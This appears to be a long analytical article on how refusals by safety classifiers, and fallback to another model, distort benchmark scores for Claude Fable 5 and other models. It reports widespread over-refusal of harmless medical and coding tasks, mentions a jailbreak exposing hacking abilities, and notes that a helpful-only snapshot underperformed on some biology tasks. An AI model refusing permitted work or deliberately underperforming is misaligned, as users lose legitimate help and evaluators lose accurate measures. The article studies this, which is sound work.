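Another format trigger, documented by Anthropic, is an instruction telling Claude to write out its internal reasoning, for example in a scratchpad section or a "reasoning" field. This can set off a classifier with its own category, "reasoning_extraction". Benchmark prompts often contain such instructions because earlier models did better when they wrote out their steps. An evaluator who reuses an old template could therefore get refusals on arithmetic questions.

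### Offensive posts that a model has to judge

A test of content moderation has to contain offensive posts, because the model's job is to judge them. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) asked models to name every violation in 1,400 posts and to apply the rules of four invented platforms to another 2,000.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B gave no usable answer on 91.9% of the first set and on about 94% of posts in the second set under three of the four sets of rules. The larger gpt-oss-120B failed on 58.3% of the first set and on 38% to 46% of the second under the same three sets of rules. Dong and colleagues recorded the failures as refusals, attributed them to the models' safety training, and left both models out of the main results.

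Under the fourth set of rules, for a discussion forum about programming, the failure rate fell to 32.9% for gpt-oss-20B and 12.7% for gpt-oss-120B. The 2,000 posts were the same, so offensive posts alone can't account for the drop. The wording of the rules may have mattered, or something else may have differed between the runs.

It is also uncertain how many of the failures were refusals. The most common failure was an empty reply, and Dong and colleagues did not test what caused it. Both gpt-oss models reason before they answer, so some empty replies may have come from reaching the output cap rather than from refusals. The stop reasons would distinguish the two, but without them, the figure of over 90% is best read as an upper limit on refusals by gpt-oss-20B.

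### Refusals in the middle of a task

An agent can pass the first check and still be stopped by a refusal many steps later. On the day Claude Fable 5.1 was released, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, ran the model 10,552 times on its biology benchmarks. Refusals ended all of the longest tasks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks.

The timing of a refusal is some evidence of its source. On biosecurity tasks, most refusals came almost at once, which suggests that a classifier checking the prompt caused them. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, it had produced about 1,900 output tokens and about 500 reasoning tokens, and had run four commands. The instructions had evidently passed the first check, so something that appeared later must have triggered the refusal.

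LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the refusals, because in 40% of these interrupted runs the model had opened a file in .h5ad format, which biologists use for measurements of individual cells. But LatchBio doesn't report how often the model opened such files in runs that finished. If the model opened them just as often in those runs, the files would not explain the refusals. The model's own code or comments could also have triggered the refusals.

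Subject matter had a clear effect here too. The model almost always refused work on pathogens and refused some analysis of how human genetic variants affect drug response. It never refused a task on mice, zebrafish or other model organisms, and rarely refused to write general data-processing code. These patterns come from tasks that differ in many ways, so they are weaker evidence about cause than Weidener and colleagues' matched prompts.

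LatchBio also ran the same tasks in different harnesses. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Something in the harness must affect refusals, perhaps its instructions, its tools or the way it presents data. Neither harness always produces fewer refusals. Claude Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on every benchmark except the biosecurity ones. The MMLU test used only Claude Code, so its refusal rates may not hold for other software.

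Long tasks also give a classifier more chances to raise a false alarm. Weidener and colleagues point out that a single refusal can end an automated task. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, an agent would finish a 20-step task only 36% of the time. A classifier that looks accurate on single questions can therefore stop most long tasks, which may partly explain why Fable 5.1 completed none of LatchBio's longest ones.

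## What refusals did to measured accuracy

When refusals are the only invalid answers, the two ways of scoring them differ by a simple product:

answered-only accuracy − all-items accuracy = refusal rate × answered-only accuracy.

A refusal rate of 20% lowers a model's score by 19 points if it gets 95% of its answers right, and by 10 points if it gets 50% right. Refusals therefore lower scores most on easy benchmarks, where good models would otherwise score almost the same.

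### DeepSeek-R1 and Chinese SimpleQA

An early published example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. On Chinese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 scored 63.7%, while DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, scored 68.0%. In the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues attributed R1's lower score mainly to its tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training. They wrote that R1 could score over 70% without that training.

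The revised version leaves out this explanation but adds scores for each stage of training. The final stage, which introduced rewards for safe responses, lowered the Chinese SimpleQA score from 66.9% to 63.7%. No earlier stage reached 70%. The final stage also raised the English SimpleQA score from 24.9% to 30.1%, so whatever lowered the Chinese score did not affect factual questions in general.

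That pattern fits the original explanation, but the final stage also trained the model for helpfulness and reasoning, and neither version reports how many questions R1 refused. If refusals alone lowered the score from 70% to 63.7%, R1 must have refused about 9% of the questions. R1 did refuse some questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) investigated these refusals in *R1dacted* and distinguished them from the usual safeguards against harmful content.

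On safety benchmarks, refusals can raise a score. DeepSeek's own service adds an external filter that checks conversations for risky keywords and sends the matches to DeepSeek-V3 for review. The filter can retract a response, and Guo and colleagues counted its refusals as safe responses. On HarmBench, a set of requests that a model should decline, the filter raised R1's safety score from 35.0% to 89.3%. On the company's own 1,120 safety questions, it reduced unsafe responses from 25.2% to 8.5% and raised refusals from 5.6% to 27.3%. A developer can therefore improve a safety score with a filter that would lower accuracy on harmless questions.

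### Claude Fable 5 on eight biomedical benchmarks

Refusals had a much larger effect on Claude Fable 5. Okonkwo and colleagues tested it in July 2026 alongside two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5. They used four text benchmarks and four with medical images, and sent each question once, without worked examples or extended reasoning. Software scored every response against a fixed answer key, so no judge model could affect the results.

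The researchers logged refusals separately from wrong answers. They counted a response as a refusal if the stop reason marked it as one or if the text matched a fixed list of refusal phrases, and applied the same rule to all four models. Fable 5 refused questions on six of the eight benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, all items | Fable 5, answered only | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
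| MedQA (US medical licensing questions) | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% (GPT-5) |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% (Opus 4.6) |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% (GPT-5) |
| MedXpertQA MM (specialist exams with images) | 32 of 400 (8.0%) | about 74% | 80.2% | 67.2% (GPT-5) |
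| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 71 of 171 (41.5%) | about 17% | 29.3% | 21.6% (Opus 4.8) |
| RareBench (rare-disease diagnosis) | 1,115 of 1,122 (99.4%) | 0.4% | 4 of 6 | 27.7% (GPT-5) |

The two approximate figures can be calculated from the refusal counts and the scores on answered questions alone. RareBench scores are the share of cases in which the model's first suggested diagnosis was correct.

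Fable 5 scored lowest of the four models on MedQA and PubMedQA when refusals were counted as wrong. A reader would conclude that Anthropic's newest model knew less medicine than the two before it. Those two models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any text benchmark, so their scores would hardly change if refusals were counted differently.

Leaving out refusals changes Fable 5's ranking less than Okonkwo and colleagues state. They write that it moves the model from last place to first wherever it refused a substantial share of questions. But with refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 was already first on both MedXpertQA benchmarks and second on PathVQA.

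The MedQA lead is also too small to establish that Fable 5 is better. The 95% confidence interval for its answered-only score, 95.3% to 97.5%, overlaps with GPT-5's, 94.8% to 96.9%. GPT-5's score covers all 1,273 questions, including those Fable 5 refused, so a proper comparison would need to score both models on the same questions.

Fable 5 refused no questions on VQA-RAD and SLAKE, two image benchmarks about medical scans, so its scores there do not depend on how refusals are counted. It scored 45.8% on VQA-RAD and 49.2% on SLAKE, while Opus 4.8, the next best model, scored 41.9% and 47.0%. The intervals overlap, but these results show no sign of a decline in ability.

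### Were the refused questions hard?

Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. Okonkwo and colleagues take this as evidence that difficulty did not cause most of the misses. Of the 258 misses, 222 were refusals and 36 were wrong answers. At least 179 of the 215 were therefore refusals, even if all 36 wrong answers were among them.

The share of Fable 5's refused questions on which all three other models succeeded was therefore between 81% and 97%. Their individual scores imply that this share was between 85% and 94% over the whole benchmark. The refused questions may have been slightly harder or easier than average, but they were clearly not concentrated among the hardest. This supports reading the 96.6% as close to what Fable 5 would have scored on the full set.

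The same evidence is weaker for the other text benchmarks. Only 34.6% of the PubMedQA questions that Fable 5 missed were answered correctly by all three other models, and only 13.0% of those it missed on MedXpertQA Text. This is partly because these benchmarks are harder for every model, so all three succeed on fewer questions. Wrong answers also make up a larger share of Fable 5's misses. On PubMedQA, for example, it refused 200 questions and answered 150 incorrectly.

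Refusals were more closely related to a question's subject than to its difficulty. On MedQA, questions from Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. Fable 5 refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest. On MedXpertQA MM, it refused about 29% of questions labelled basic science and 4% of the others. Many of the refused questions there described a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as how a drug receptor works. On PathVQA, the researchers found no pattern in the content of the refused questions.

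The likely cause is Anthropic's launch classifier, which the company had not yet narrowed. Okonkwo and colleagues could not confirm this, because the classifier was supposed to target dangerous dual-use content and Anthropic had reported that it would affect under 5% of sessions on average.

### Wording and disease area in RareBench

In RareBench, a model receives a list of a patient's symptoms and must give ten possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood. The first prompt described the model as a clinical decision support system assisting a specialist physician with a rare-disease case. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, returning no text for any of them, while the other models refused none. One of its other seven responses was unreadable, which left six to score.

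Okonkwo and colleagues then reran the 1,115 refused cases with a plainer prompt that only listed the patient's clinical features and asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of them (90.7%) and answered 104.

They also tested whether refusals varied with disease area, using the four collections that supply RareBench's cases. The counts below are calculated from the published refusal rates and case numbers.

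| Collection | Cases | Refusal rate | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 99.7% | 622 | 2 |
| LIRICAL | 369 | 85.4% | 315 | 54 |
| MME | 40 | 85.0% | 34 | 6 |
| HMS | 82 | 48.8% | 40 | 42 |
| Total | 1,115 | 90.7% | 1,011 | 104 |

The paper presents these as refusal rates under the original prompt, but they must come from the reworded run. Their totals, 1,011 refusals and 104 answers, match that run exactly. The HMS rate alone would mean 42 answered cases, but the original prompt produced only seven responses in the whole benchmark.

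This correction shows that disease area made little difference with the original wording. Even if all seven responses came from HMS, Fable 5 would still have refused 82 of 89 HMS cases, or 92%. Large differences between collections appeared only after the rewording, when Fable 5 stopped refusing about half of the HMS cases but only 2 of the 624 from RAMEDIS. The researchers, however, call disease area the strongest signal and consider the wording of the prompt mostly ruled out as a cause.

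Wording and disease area therefore seem to have acted together. A classifier that adds up warning signs would behave like this. The original prompt would put almost every case above the threshold, and the plainer prompt would bring down only the cases whose symptoms raised little concern. The HMS cases that Fable 5 answered were mostly adult-onset autoimmune diseases, such as lupus. The refused RAMEDIS cases that the researchers reviewed were nearly all severe inherited metabolic disorders in children, such as phenylketonuria. This mechanism is a guess, however, and it does not explain every case. For example, Fable 5 answered two of the three Marfan syndrome cases in LIRICAL and refused the other.

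Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the 104 answers. Only 0.6% of cases got a response under the original prompt, so repeating it would be expected to produce about seven answers. A change in the classifier remains possible, and repeating the original prompt on the same day would have ruled it out. The experiment also does not show which words mattered, because the plainer prompt removed the clinical role, "phenotype" and "rare disease", and asked for likely diagnoses instead of rare ones.

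Okonkwo and colleagues warn that a user who simplifies the prompt will be disappointed about nine times out of ten, but that average depends heavily on RAMEDIS, which supplied more than half of the cases. For a clinic that sees mainly adult autoimmune disease, the HMS figure of about one in two would be a better guide.

Fable 5 refused nearly every case, which also weakens the tests of the remaining explanations. It refused all 621 cases with a symptom code related to early death and 98.6% of the 501 without one. The researchers treat the two rates as equal and rule out such codes as the trigger. But all seven cases it responded to had no such code, which would happen by chance only about once in 290 times. Most of the metabolic cases the researchers reviewed had these codes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the codes from the effect of the disease.

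Two further tests were even less informative. The first compared cases dominated by disease mechanisms with cases dominated by outward symptoms, but the refusal rates were 100.0% and 99.4%, which left almost no room for a difference. The second tested whether longer symptom lists caused refusals, but it used a pilot in which the model answered only 2 of 25 reworded cases. The 104 answers from the full rerun would have allowed a much better test.

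On those 104 cases, Fable 5's first diagnosis was correct 39.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% to 27.7% for the other models on the full benchmark. Its top ten included the correct diagnosis 47.1% of the time, slightly below the other models' range of 47.5% to 56.8%. Because the 104 cases include so few metabolic disorders, neither comparison is good evidence of how Fable 5 would rank on the full benchmark. The top-ten result does contradict the paper's general claim that Fable 5 does at least as well as the others wherever it answers.

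### GlobeBench and refusals labelled as cyber

A benchmark without biology content can also trigger refusals at this scale. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can simulate the environments in which developers train AI agents. A model reads the record of an agent's actions and the environment's responses, then predicts the response to one more action. In one game, for example, the agent had used up its item-making quota eleven turns earlier, so the correct prediction was an error message.

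The 1,632 items cover programming, business software, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogue. Researchers at Patronus AI, a company that tests AI systems, got the correct responses by running each action in real software or in simulators they wrote. A program compared the predictions with these responses and passed unclear cases to a judge model.

Four of the 20 models, all from Anthropic, refused between 41% and 80% of the items. Of their 3,696 refusals, 3,674 came with a message that the request had triggered restrictions on harmful cyber content. The other 22 came with a message citing Anthropic's terms on reverse engineering or duplicating its models' outputs. Neither message identifies which part of an item caused the refusal. Items are long, with a median of about 27,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and many involve command lines, databases or access permissions.

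The researchers counted refusals as failures in the main results because a simulator that returns nothing is useless for training an agent. They also calculated the four models' scores with refusals excluded from the denominator. The table gives these scores, with ranks out of 20, alongside those of some models that refused nothing.

| Model | Refused | All items | Rank | Without refusals | Rank |
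|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 49.57% | 1 | 49.57% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 28.13% | 2 | 28.13% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 (41.4%) | 26.35% | 3 | 44.93% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0 | 25.31% | 4 | 25.31% | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 25.18% | 5 | 25.18% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 (40.9%) | 21.63% | 10 | 36.62% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 20.04% | 11 | 20.04% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 (64.0%) | 15.93% | 13 | 44.22% | 3 |
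| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 (80.2%) | 7.29% | 18 | 36.84% | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks first whether refusals are counted as failures or excluded, but excluding them moves the four models that refused into second through fifth place. Fable 5 rises from 18th to 4th. Counting refusals as failures makes it appear much worse at this task than the older Opus 4.8.

A change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in ability. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in September, the score on all items rose from 7.29% to 21.63%, while the score excluding refused items stayed almost the same. Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from fewer refusals. But the two models answered different sets of items, so Fable 5.1 may still have been better at the task.

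Saban and colleagues warn against comparing models on scores that exclude refusals, because a model's refusals determine which items it is scored on. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of the 526 programming items but only 11 of the 334 games, and games had the highest average success rate of the five domains.

The length of the record also affected which items some models refused. Across all 20 models, success averaged 42.3% when the event that determined the answer was at most 40 turns back, and 11.4% when it was further back. Opus 5 refused 40.7% of the items with a recent event and 72.6% of those with a distant one, so the items it answered were easier than average. A model with these average success rates would score about 19% on the benchmark's full mix of recent and distant items and about 25% on the mix that Opus 5 answered. This difference could explain part of Opus 5's 16-point lead over Grok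 4.6, but probably not all of it. Opus 5.5 refused recent and distant items at similar rates, 39.0% and 42.4%, so this bias hardly affects its score.

The four models' scores without refusals still include some invalid answers. On another 82 items, Fable 5.1 used its entire output cap of 65,536 tokens without returning a visible answer. Excluding these items too would raise its score from 36.6% to 40.0% and put it ahead of Fable 5. But almost all of them belonged to a type with an average success rate of about 4%, so 40.0% is probably too high.

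Refusals also affect comparisons between groups of models. Saban and colleagues report success rates of 23.5% for 12 closed general-purpose models and 15.3% for six whose weights are public. The closed group gave no usable response on 19.3% of its attempts, almost entirely because of the Claude refusals, while the open group had only one such attempt. Counting only usable responses raises the closed group's success rate to 29.2% and widens the gap from about 8 percentage points to 14.

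Other findings are less sensitive to refusals. Across all 20 models, success was 25.1 points lower on items with a distant event than on other items that tested the same skill. Without the four models that refused, the gap was 26.7 points.

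## Scores when another model answers the refused questions

When an evaluator switches on fallback, most refusals no longer score zero, because a second model answers the blocked question. The harness may record the score for that answer under the first model's name. Many published scores for Claude Fable 5 are therefore partly scores for Claude Opus 4.8, the older Anthropic model that took over its blocked requests at launch. Okonkwo and colleagues ran their biomedical tests without fallback, so Fable 5's refusals sharply lowered its scores on those tests.

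### How a request reaches the second model

A safety classifier flags the request, Fable 5 stops or never begins, and the system sends the request to another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes three arrangements:

- In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, the switch is automatic, and the app tells the user which model answered.
- In some other Claude interfaces, the switch is also automatic and users can't turn it off. The software records it as an event in the session.
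- Through the API, which lets programs send requests directly to the model, there is no switch by default. The program receives a refusal with a category such as "cyber".

Anthropic leaves the choice of a second model to the API user, who can name up to three, accept Anthropic's recommendation for each category of refusal, or write their own retry code. Because the API does not switch models automatically, a model that the evaluator did not choose cannot answer unnoticed.

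Claude Code is harder to audit. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, it automatically moved flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. In the test with school biology questions, however, Claude Code returned an error instead.

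When an API user enables fallback, the response includes the name of the model that answered and a marker showing where that model took over. A harness that saves only the answer text loses both. If a classifier interrupts a streamed response, the second model continues from the text already written, so one answer can contain text from two models. Without streaming, the second model starts the answer from the beginning.

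Counting the markers can badly understate how much of the work the fallback model did. After a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. No model refuses those requests, so the replies have no marker. If Fable 5 refuses at step 10 of a 50-step task, the log may show one marker even though Opus 4.8 did steps 10 through 50. However, the usage record in each reply lists the model that ran.

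Some refusals remain even with fallback on. Anthropic recommends no fallback for prompts that ask for the model's internal reasoning. If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal, so a run at a busy time may contain more refusals scored as zero. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its Inspect harness ignores the fallback setting for batch jobs and for requests sent through the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex and Azure.

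### Blended scores at Artificial Analysis

Before Fable 5 launched, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with Opus 4.8 as the fallback and counted both models' answers. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 answered in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but Artificial Analysis recorded only 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of practical work tasks. Anthropic had announced that fallback would affect under 5% of sessions. The index's 8% rate is consistent with that figure, because flagged subjects come up more often in its several science exams than in ordinary use.

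A blended score and a fallback rate together limit how much the second model can have contributed. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam with Opus 4.8 answering the diverted questions, while Opus 4.8 alone scored a little under 46%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the diverted questions as on the rest, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points, leaving Fable 5 with about 49%, still more than Opus 4.8 scored alone. If Opus 4.8 got every diverted question right, it supplied about 9 points, leaving Fable 5 with only 44%.

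Artificial Analysis reported a blended score of 66 for Fable 5.1, with fallback accounting for about 4% of output tokens. This 4% is not comparable with the earlier 8%, which was a share of tasks. An agent task can use far more tokens than an exam question, so if most diverted tasks are exam questions, their share of tokens will be much lower than their share of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* labels the model "Default Fallback", so readers can see that the score belongs to a combination of models.

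### Two scores from one run

Vals AI also ran both models with fallback, but it published a second set of scores that counts a task as failed if another model helped with it. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the figures for Fable 5.1, and The Batch gives the stricter scores for Fable 5.

| Model and benchmark | Fallback answers counted | Assisted tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
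| Fable 5, Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Vals Index | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| Fable 5.1, Legal Research Bench | 55.29% | 54.33% |
| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8's answers to the questions it refused no longer counted. Its score dropped by 37.6 points because Opus 4.8 had supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the run. The overall index fell by only 0.22 points, presumably because it gives little or no weight to the affected benchmarks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists GPQA, MMLU Pro, MMMU and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as the main ones.

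Readers can also use the two scores to work out how Fable 5.1 did on the tasks it finished alone. On SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running, another model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The two scores correspond to 60 and 28 successes.

| SRE Bench tasks | Number | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished by Fable 5.1 alone | 67 | 28 | 41.8% |
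| Assisted by another model | 195 | 32 | 16.4% |
| All | 262 | 60 | 22.9% |

Fable 5.1's score could be 10.69%, 22.90% or 41.8%. The 41.8% figure is probably too high for the whole benchmark, because the 67 tasks that were not flagged may have been easier. The assisted tasks may also have scored poorly because a second model had to take over unfinished work.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, the same calculation gives 211 successes in 244 unassisted tasks (86.5%) and 16 in 23 assisted ones (70%). The stricter score counts those 16 successes as failures even if Fable 5.1 did most of the work before the switch, so it is a low estimate of what Fable 5.1 contributed.

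### Separating the tasks that Fable 5 finished alone

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of long professional tasks developed with more than 250 industry experts. According to The Batch, the safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks to another model, and the evaluators scored these separately from those Fable 5 finished alone.

| Model and harness | Tasks Fable 5 finished alone | Diverted tasks | All tasks |
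|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | not given | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | not given | not given |

Fable 5's three percentages do not fit a diverted share of 35%, which would give a total of 21.0%. A total of 22.0% would require a diverted share of 15%.

Slightly different sets of tasks could explain the mismatch. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) lists 152 tasks in the benchmark's overall split. If each model had one attempt per task, 101 is the only number of tasks up to 152 that produces all three percentages in the first column, with 23, 24 and 16 passes. That would leave 51 tasks, or 34% of the 152, which is close to the reported share. Passing 9 of those 51 would give 17.6%. Adding the 9 passes to the 23 would give an overall score of 32 out of 152, or 21.1%.

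The published totals of 22.0% and 24.0% match 33 and 36 passes in 150 tasks instead. If this reconstruction is right, the discrepancy comes from one pass and two tasks, and the safeguards did divert about a third of the benchmark. The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% would then rest on so few passes that it could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 seems to have passed about the same share of the diverted tasks as of the others, so there is no sign that the diverted tasks were harder.

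The later leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with a pass rate of 38.2% in Claude Code. It has columns for cost, running time and tokens but none for fallback, although Opus 5.5 also has classifiers that can refuse requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked for each benchmark score to be reported with the percentage of tasks that triggered a safeguard.

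### Scores that change when the safeguards change

A developer can retune a classifier without releasing a new model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in its first two months.

Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against helping competitors build frontier language models. This safeguard altered the model's capabilities while it was running. In the first change, which came within days of launch, Anthropic replaced it with fallback to an Opus model by 11 June. The original safeguard was harder for evaluators to handle, because a weakened answer from Fable 5 itself may leave no refusal or switch to count.

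On 12 June the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that exposed the model's hacking abilities. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Fable 5 came back with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests, according to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks, repeated its tests. APEX-SWE has an Integration part, in which models build and connect systems, and an Observability part, in which they diagnose faults from the data that running software produces. The Opus 4.8 scores come from Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*.

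| APEX-SWE | Fable 5, June | Fable 5, July | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% | 47.3% |
| Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% | 43.3% |
| Average of the two | 65.5% | 54.8% | 45.3% |

Almost the entire loss was in Observability, where the score fell most of the way to that of Opus 4.8. Mercor does not give the share of diverted tasks. If Opus 4.8 took over whole tasks and solved them at its usual rate, the classifier must have diverted about 73% of tasks. A smaller share would explain the drop if Opus 4.8 did worse than usual when it took over partway through a task.

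Indirect evidence suggests that a change in the underlying model did not cause the lower score. On APEX-Agents, which tests professional services work, Fable 5 scored 43.6% in June and 43.3% in July, and it met an average of 59.2% of the criteria both times. A weaker model would probably have scored lower there too. Neither Mercor nor the newsletter reports a check of the weights.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules for the biology classifier, produced new training data and retrained it. The announcement describes no change to Fable 5 itself. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Fallbacks could therefore drop much more on a general medicine benchmark than on a virology benchmark.

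Anthropic's August announcement also names Opus 5, not Opus 4.8, as the model that takes over. A stronger fallback can raise a blended score even if Fable 5 and its refusal rate stay the same. In July, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5 was more than 100 rating points ahead of Fable 5 on GDPval-AA v2 and 146 ahead on AA-Briefcase, another test of office work. On such tasks, a refusal could improve the result. But Inspect's documentation lists Opus 4.8 as the only fallback that the API permits for Fable 5, so the fallback model may depend on how Fable 5 is accessed.

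These changes make it hard to interpret small differences between two scores for the same model. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in June and cited 55.5% in September. It does not explain the difference. A looser classifier, a better fallback model, a revised test or chance could each account for the 2.5 points.

Vals AI found that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, still often refused tasks close to biology and cybersecurity despite the August update. Because of refusals, 74% of SRE Bench tasks needed another model. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* recommends enabling fallback so that a late refusal doesn't waste the work already done.

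### The same weights with fewer safeguards

Anthropic can avoid much of this difficulty because it also has Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but not the new classifiers. Anthropic's system card reports results for one or both models, depending on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
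| SWE-bench Pro (harder software problems) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer's screen) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The two versions are almost equal on the first three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a classifier interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 did the remaining work on those attempts.

The 3.7-point gap there is larger than expected from the difference between the models. If Mythos 5's average applied to the uninterrupted attempts and Opus 4.8's average to the interrupted ones, Fable 5 would have scored about 86.9%. Its actual score implies a success rate of about 70% on the interrupted attempts. Those tasks may be harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may do worse when continuing another model's work. Some of the gap could also be due to chance.

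Anthropic's comparison holds the weights fixed, so it is better evidence about safeguards than a comparison of two different models. Mythos 5 scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond in Anthropic's tests, close to the blended 93.18% that Vals AI reported for Fable 5. Blended scores may be less accurate estimates of the underlying model on other benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is so easy for current models that Anthropic plans to stop reporting it, so having Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 refuses lowers the score only slightly.

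"Fewer safeguards" can also mean different things for different testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 does not include Fable 5's classifiers, but the launch announcement describes narrower exemptions. Security partners would get a version with the cyber safeguards lifted, and selected biologists would get one with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cyber safeguards in place. If one of those biologists ran a hacking benchmark, the model's score would still include refusals.

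For some tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the safeguards that teach it to decline harmful requests. Even this version considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic expected this earlier snapshot and the final model to have similar abilities in these areas but did not compare them directly.

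### The model, the product or the weights

The possible scores can differ widely, as they do on ProgramBench. In each task, an agent receives a finished program without its source code and has to write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5's cyber classifiers block this kind of work, so Anthropic published no Fable 5 score. The first three entries in the last column are the scores each method would give if the classifiers diverted every task, as The Batch's chart indicates. Only the Mythos 5 range is a published result for these weights.

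| What the evaluator scores | Question it answers | Result on ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with refusals as failures | How much work does Fable 5 complete for a developer without fallback? | 0% |
| Fable 5, on unassisted tasks only | How well does it do on the tasks its safeguards let it finish? | no score |
| Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as fallback | How well does the combined product work? | about 79–88%, the range for Opus 4.8 |
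| Mythos 5 | What can the shared weights do without the classifiers? | 84–93% |

The argument for scoring Fable 5 alone is that a model's score should count only its own answers. A developer choosing between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 needs to know what Fable 5 adds, since it launched at twice the price per token. A blended score of 93% on GPQA Diamond doesn't show that Opus 4.8 supplied two-fifths of the correct answers. Blended scores also compare a pair of models with single models, although the second model in the pair answers only after a refusal and can't correct the first model's wrong answers.

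The argument for scoring the product is that the public can't use Fable 5 without its classifiers. When Fable 5 refuses, people using Anthropic's apps receive Opus 4.8's answer, so scoring the refusal as zero would misrepresent what they receive. But a zero is accurate for a developer who has not enabled fallback. A product score therefore has to be measured with the intended user's settings, and it needs a date because the safeguards change.

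Neither approach measures the ability behind the safeguards, and that ability matters most for research on AI progress and for assessing risk. Someone who steals the weights or defeats the classifiers can use abilities that the safeguards on Fable 5 normally block. On Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress when the system blocked its flagged responses, and performed about as well as Opus 4.8 when fallback was on. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit a security flaw. Independent evaluators could not check this at launch because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

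## Telling a refusal, a cut-off answer and a wrong answer apart

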